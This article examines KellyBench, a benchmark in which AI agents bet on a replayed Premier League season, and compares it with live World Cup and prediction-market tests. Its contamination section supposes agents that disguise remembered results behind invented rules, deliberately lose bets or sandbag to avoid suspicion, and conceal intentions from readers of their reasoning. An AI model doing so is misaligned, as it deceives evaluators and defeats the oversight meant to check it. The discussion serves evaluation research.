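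The experienced human modeller's return of +5.1% could also reflect luck. The modeller's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of a loss, which on a bell curve means an expected profit of only about 0.3 standard deviations. Even if those probabilities were exactly right, it would take about 84 seasons of such betting to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant profit.

Grady and colleagues also report a Sharpe ratio (average profit divided by its variability) of 0.96 for this strategy, but they do not explain how they scaled it. If they scaled it to the season's 39 bets, the profit was 0.96 standard errors above zero. In that case, a bettor with no edge, betting at odds without a bookmaker's margin, would do at least that well about one time in six.

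Three of the 25 AI runs had higher returns than the modeller. The returns alone do not establish that the modeller would beat GPT-5.4 or Claude in another season. The modeller's much higher sophistication score is better evidence of a difference in method than the returns are, because it depends less on who won the matches.

### How many bets it would take

A bettor with a 2% edge expects to make 2p per pound staked. At odds of 2.00, each £1 bet wins or loses £1, so its standard deviation is also about £1, or fifty times the expected profit. The number of equal, independent bets needed to detect an edge m is

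n ≈ (2.8 × s/m)²

where s is the standard deviation of the profit per pound staked. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. With s = 1 and m = 0.02, n is about 19,600.

Higher odds require more bets, because the winnings are rarer and larger:

| Odds | Bets needed to detect a 2% edge | Seasons, with one bet on every match |
|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 6,200 | 16 |
| 2.00 | 19,600 | 52 |
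| 4.00 | 59,600 | 157 |
| 10.00 | 180,000 | 473 |

At odds of 2.00, detecting an edge this small would already take longer than the Premier League has existed. An agent that placed one bet per matchday would need 163 seasons. Even betting on all 7,980 earlier matches for which agents had odds would be enough only to detect an edge of about 3% or more.

Detecting an expected loss of 5p per pound staked would take about 3,100 bets at odds of 2.00, or about eight seasons of betting on every match. GPT-5.4 placed only about 575 bets across all five runs, and many of them were probably on the same matches.

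Spreading the 25 runs over five seasons would have provided more information for about the same money. Running a model once in each of five seasons reduces the luck of both the season and the model's choices, giving its average a variance of (σ_s² + σ_c²)/5, whereas five runs in one season reduce only the luck in its choices. However, the developers would have needed suitable data for each season, and could not have compared a model's different choices on the same matches.

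## Whether the models knew the scores, and how AI has done on live events

The 2023–24 season ended in May 2024, before the knowledge cutoff of every model in the KellyBench paper, so the models' training data probably included the scores and the final league table. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data contains a test's answers. ThinkAdvisor (2026), a website for financial advisers, gives the example of asking a model how it would have traded in March 2020 when its training data already included what markets did that month.

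### What an agent could know

An agent that remembered the scores would be like Kelly's gambler with a perfect wire. Suppose it remembered one result per matchday, backed it at odds of 1.50 and staked a cautious 10% of its bankroll each time. Every bet would add 5% to the bankroll, and the original £220 would grow to about £77,000 after 120 matchdays.

A model could also know how a season went without remembering any individual score. Grady and colleagues give the example of a model that knows Leicester City won the league in 2015–16 and so could back them all season. In 2023–24, it would have helped to know that all three newly promoted clubs were relegated, or that matches averaged 3.28 goals instead of the usual 2.67.

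If goals follow a Poisson distribution, that higher average raises the chance of three or more goals in a typical match from 50% to 64%. The odds for over 2.5 goals on the opening day were 1.67, at which this increase turns an expected loss of 17p per pound staked into an expected profit of 6p. The real advantage would have been smaller, because odds differ between matches and bookmakers could adjust them as the goals were scored.

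Finally, an agent could look up the results online. The blocked network prevents this, but it cannot remove what a model learned in training.

### The safeguards against remembered results

To keep agents from using their memory, KellyBench relies on telling them to follow a rules-based strategy or lose the bankroll. Grady and colleagues compare this to the discipline a human analyst needs to keep remembered events out of a backtest.

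The betting tools accept any valid stake, whatever the reason for it, so someone has to read the record of a run to check whether the agent obeyed the rule. The developers advise outside evaluators to do this and to disqualify agents that ignore it. They also suggest that a second AI model could penalise violations during training, but their public version does not include this by default.

One GPT-5.4 run shows why the rule is necessary. Before the season's opening match, the agent wrote that it had knowledge up to 2026, that it knew Burnley had lost 0–3 to Manchester City, and that this suggested betting on an away win and over 2.5 goals. Staking everything on over 2.5 goals would have turned £220 into £367 in one day. But the agent wrote that it had to rely on a model, and it followed the model's recommendations.

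A less honest agent could have searched for a rule that favoured City and then claimed to be betting on City because of the rule. Grady and colleagues would expect such an agent to keep changing its rules to fit the results it remembered. They saw no sign of this and describe the agents as notably non-adaptive. That description fits most of the models but not GPT-5.4, which changed its strategy in all five runs and is the only model they quote recalling a score. The record may not show whether an agent changed a rule because of new results or remembered ones.

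Knowledge of the season as a whole would be even easier to hide. Forecasters often raise the probability of a draw above what a simple Poisson model gives, as Dixon and Coles did. An agent that knew 2023–24 had few draws could leave out this correction. A reader would see only a simple model, which an agent without that knowledge might also have built.

The 25 runs contain about 17,700 tool calls, which makes such checks harder. The developers do not report how often agents mentioned a result they remembered.

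### Why the losses count against contamination

Grady and colleagues argue that the agents did not make effective use of any knowledge of the season, because the agents lost money. To hide such knowledge behind a plausible strategy, the agents would also have needed skilled reasoning about football, but their strategies were unsophisticated. The argument holds only if the models were trying to do well. The developers consider deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, unlikely but cannot rule it out.

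Individual bets also suggest that the models didn't remember the results. Claude's program gave Burnley a 40.1% chance against Manchester City, and a Kimi agent estimated an edge of 233% on Sheffield United, who finished bottom. Even a vague memory of the final table would have been a reason to avoid both bets.

The models' log loss is better evidence of whether they remembered results than their returns are, because it does not depend on how much they staked. On the bets they placed, all five models gave worse probabilities than the market. If an agent had remembered the result for one bet in twenty, and given it a 90% chance when the market gave it 45%, this alone would have lowered the agent's average log loss by about 0.035, more than twice the gap between GPT-5.4 and the market. Memory could still have helped a little, but only if the agent's other forecasts were worse than they appear.

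A model could remember a few results and still end with a small loss. Three winning bets at odds of 2.00, each with 8% of the bankroll, would turn a loss of 27% into one of 8%. Losing money is therefore good evidence that Kimi K2.5, which lost almost everything, didn't know the scores, but weaker evidence for GPT-5.4, which lost 7.9% on average.

It will also weaken as models improve, because a profit could come from skill or from memory. For example, the decisive bet in GPT-5.4's best run was on Aston Villa to win at Arsenal at odds of 10.00, and an agent that knew the score would have chosen the same bet. GPT-5.4 had lost its previous ten bets, which makes memory an unlikely explanation, but a more capable agent could lose some bets on purpose to avoid suspicion.

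Reading an agent's written reasoning may not settle the matter either, because it does not necessarily include everything that influenced the agent's decision. The developers also warn that future agents might conceal their intentions. They relied on GPT-5.4 to disclose its information about Burnley, which it did without being asked.

### Which way the bias runs

Contamination would normally raise returns, so if some knowledge of the season did leak into the bets, the models would have lost even more without it. Contamination therefore cannot explain their losses. It could still affect the ranking, because a model that remembered the season better would have an advantage unrelated to forecasting skill.

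The safeguard may have lowered returns by discouraging agents from rejecting absurd bets, such as Claude's on promoted clubs. A human analyst could skip such a bet.

The developers could estimate how much of the season the models have memorized by asking each one to list the 380 results without using tools. Replacing the clubs' names would be less reliable, since the odds, the fixture list and the players' ages and heights would help a model identify them. The safest remedy is to test models on matches that have not yet been played.

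### Forecasting the 2026 World Cup

The World Cup, held from 11 June to 19 July 2026, gave researchers 104 such matches. Ding and colleagues tested four models, which also placed virtual bets, and treated the betting market as a fifth competitor. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) tested seven models for a project of the universities of Cologne, Munich and Paderborn. Each model forecast every match twelve times, once for each combination of three times before kick-off, web search on or off, and two versions of the question, for a total of 8,736 forecasts. According to *Artificial intelligence football championship*, a University of Cologne article about the project, a high ranking does not prove that a model understands football.

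Two other tests have almost identical names. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) had six models with web search predict seven things about each match, including the result, the exact score and the winner after a handicap. *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 systems, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had also been tested on KellyBench.

*Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting* (Varghese, Bickmann and Sandmann, 2026) also used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no other model. For the last 56 matches, the model filled four roles. One agent studied statistics, another read team news, a third criticised their forecasts and a fourth combined everything into a final forecast.

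The table below gives the Brier score for two of the studies. This score adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the actual result, counted as 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. If a forecaster gives a home win 60%, a draw 25% and an away win 15%, and the home team wins, the score is 0.4² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.245. Lower scores are better, and giving each outcome one third always scores 0.667.

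| Study | Measure | AI systems | Market or bookmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Brier score | 0.471 to 0.483 | 0.469 |
| Schröder and colleagues | Brier score, two hours before kick-off | 0.497 (best model) | 0.498 |
| Wang, Bian and colleagues | Correct results | 61.5% to 66.3% | 64.4% |
| Wang, Gui and colleagues | Correct results | 58.6% to 70.7% | 68.3% |
| Varghese and colleagues | Actual score among three guesses | 23 of 56 (news agent) | 23 of 56 |

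In every study, the best AI system did about as well as the market. There were small leads on either side, but 104 matches are too few to make them convincing evidence of a difference. Schröder and colleagues also found no significant difference between any two of their seven models.

Scores from different studies are not comparable. The market's Brier score (higher is worse) was 0.469 in one study and 0.498 in another, although both covered the same matches. The worse score came from closing odds, which normally reflect more information than the opening odds used in the other study. So the two datasets may also differ in some other way, such as how they recorded the results.

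The models matched the market partly because they had access to its odds. In the test by Ding and colleagues, the correlation between each model's probabilities and the market's was between 0.97 and 0.99, and all four models rated the same result most likely in 92% of matches. The six models tested by Wang, Bian and colleagues picked the bookmaker's favourite in 86% to 90% of matches.

Copying explains only part of this performance. Without web search, the seven models in Schröder's test had an average Brier score of 0.535 a day before kick-off, about four-fifths of the way from blind guessing to the closing odds. Web search improved the average to 0.512, and waiting until two hours before kick-off improved it by only another 0.002. Varghese's agents were told not to use odds, and the news agent still found the exact score as often as the market did. However, the market's single most likely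 score was correct 11 times, compared with 7 for the agent's.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made reasonable forecasts when it was asked directly about a match and allowed to search for news. Its Brier score was the best in Schröder's test and the worst of the four in Ding's, but close to the market's in both. It did badly in KellyBench, where it had to build a forecasting program and manage a bankroll for a whole season, and went bankrupt in three of five runs.

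In most KellyBench runs, the agents misjudged draws or outsiders. But at the World Cup, Ding's four models gave draws an average probability of 23% to 24%, compared with 23% in the market, and 26% of matches ended level after 90 minutes. The six models tested by Wang, Bian and colleagues predicted only 8 to 14 draws when 27 occurred, but their probabilities were not necessarily wrong. A draw is seldom the most likely of the three results, so a forecaster who must name one result will rarely choose it.

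The virtual bets are weaker evidence than the forecasts. Grok made the largest profit, about 10 cents per dollar staked. But betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have made the same profit per dollar, because favourites won more often than their odds implied. Over 104 such bets, luck moves the average profit by about 7 cents per dollar in either direction (one standard deviation), so neither profit is strong evidence of an edge.

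Varghese's results also bear on a setup that the KellyBench developers did not try, in which several agents share the work. The combined forecast included the actual score in 18 of 56 matches, fewer than either specialist's forecast. The two specialists agreed on at least two of their three guesses in 50 matches, so combining them added little.

### Trading at live prices

Live markets test whether agents can profit from their forecasts when they can't already know the outcomes. In the closest test to KellyBench, *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 of real money each. The models traded from 12 January to 9 March 2026 on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts that pay out if a given event happens. They could search the web, keep notes and make a new decision every 15 to 45 minutes.

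All six agents lost money on Kalshi, between 16.0% and 30.8% of their starting balance. On Polymarket, a similar exchange where they began trading on 9 February, they lost 1.1% on average. They could search all of Polymarket for promising contracts but had to choose from a fixed list on Kalshi. The wider choice may have reduced their losses, but they also traded on Polymarket for only half as long.

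None of these accounts was wiped out, partly because Zhang and colleagues limited each agent to 15% of its account in any one market. KellyBench has no such limit.

Trading costs can explain part of the losses. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, the true chance is 50%, and sellers ask for 52 cents. A buyer loses an average of 2 cents, or about 4% of the stake, before any fees. An agent that keeps changing its position pays such costs repeatedly. Each agent made a decision every 15 to 45 minutes, which gave it about 1,800 to 5,500 opportunities to trade.

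In a smaller trial, reported in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), Gemini 3 traded on Kalshi with $200 for 26 days in April and May and made a profit of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the profit was only 24%, so a few contracts produced much of the gain. The researchers had excluded contracts with ambiguous rules and the kinds of questions on which language models forecast poorly.

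HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes another live test, in which ten agents began trading in April 2026 with $100,000 each, the same tools and the same live data. They could trade major currencies, precious metals and an American share index, and could use leverage, which magnifies both gains and losses. Trading in the same market makes the comparison fair, but it also means every agent is tested on the same few months, much as all KellyBench runs share one season.

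### Matching forecasters and beating prices

AI systems have also caught up with strong human forecasters on broader questions. In September 2026, they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI system had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

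A forecaster can do very well in such a contest without being able to make money betting. Forecasting scores are based on accuracy, so someone who agrees with a good consensus scores about as well as the consensus. Betting odds already reflect that consensus, so a bettor whose probabilities match the bookmaker's has no advantage and still pays the margin.

Profit depends on whether the bettor's errors differ from the market's. Suppose a team's true chance is 54% and the odds, with the margin removed, imply 50%. Forecasters who estimate 50% and 58% are equally far from the truth, so they have the same expected Brier score. At odds of 1.90, the 58% forecaster sees an edge and bets, earning about 2.6p per pound staked on average. The 50% forecaster agrees with the market, sees no edge, and can only break even by not betting. The World Cup models were mostly like the 50% forecaster.

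Turning a good forecast into a good trade also takes separate skills. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) proposes testing those skills by keeping the forecasts fixed and replaying the same market with different trading rules. The same method could show how much the KellyBench agents lost through poorly sized bets.

### What is left of the April claim

Models that could search for news forecast World Cup matches about as well as the market, even though teams' form, injuries and tactics change from week to week. This counts against the broadest version of what Ars Technica reported when the first KellyBench results came out, which was that they suggested even the most advanced AI systems struggle to analyse the real world over long periods. Some of the World Cup models were newer than those in KellyBench, but Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in both, so progress since April cannot fully explain the difference.

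The part about long periods has held up better. In the World Cup tests, researchers or their software asked a new question before each match, checked the format of the answer and kept the schedule. The models did not have to maintain a program, recognise the end of the season or protect a bankroll. *Prediction Arena* did require models to manage money over time, and all six lost money. But it ended in March, so its results don't show how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

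### A live version of KellyBench

A live KellyBench could test both abilities together. Grady and colleagues plan to introduce one when models start to perform well or show signs of exploiting what they remember, but as of April 2026 they had given no date. In the results General Reasoning added in June, the best new model still lost about 30%, so the company had little reason to hurry. It is unclear whether it has started a live version since then.

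A live test could give agents the team news they now lack, because nobody would have to reconstruct what was public on a past date. But a Premier League season lasts nine months, and a model may be out of date before it ends. Live markets are also impractical for training, as *Beyond Forecasting* points out, because every experiment costs real money and each market takes days to settle. Replayed seasons would therefore remain useful for training even if General Reasoning moved the test to live matches.

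Schröder and colleagues were extending their project to the Premier League and the German Bundesliga for the season that began in autumn 2026. Their system records each forecast before kick-off, so it could show whether models also match the odds in the Premier League, the league KellyBench uses. This may provide part of a live test, but the system does not give the models a bankroll.
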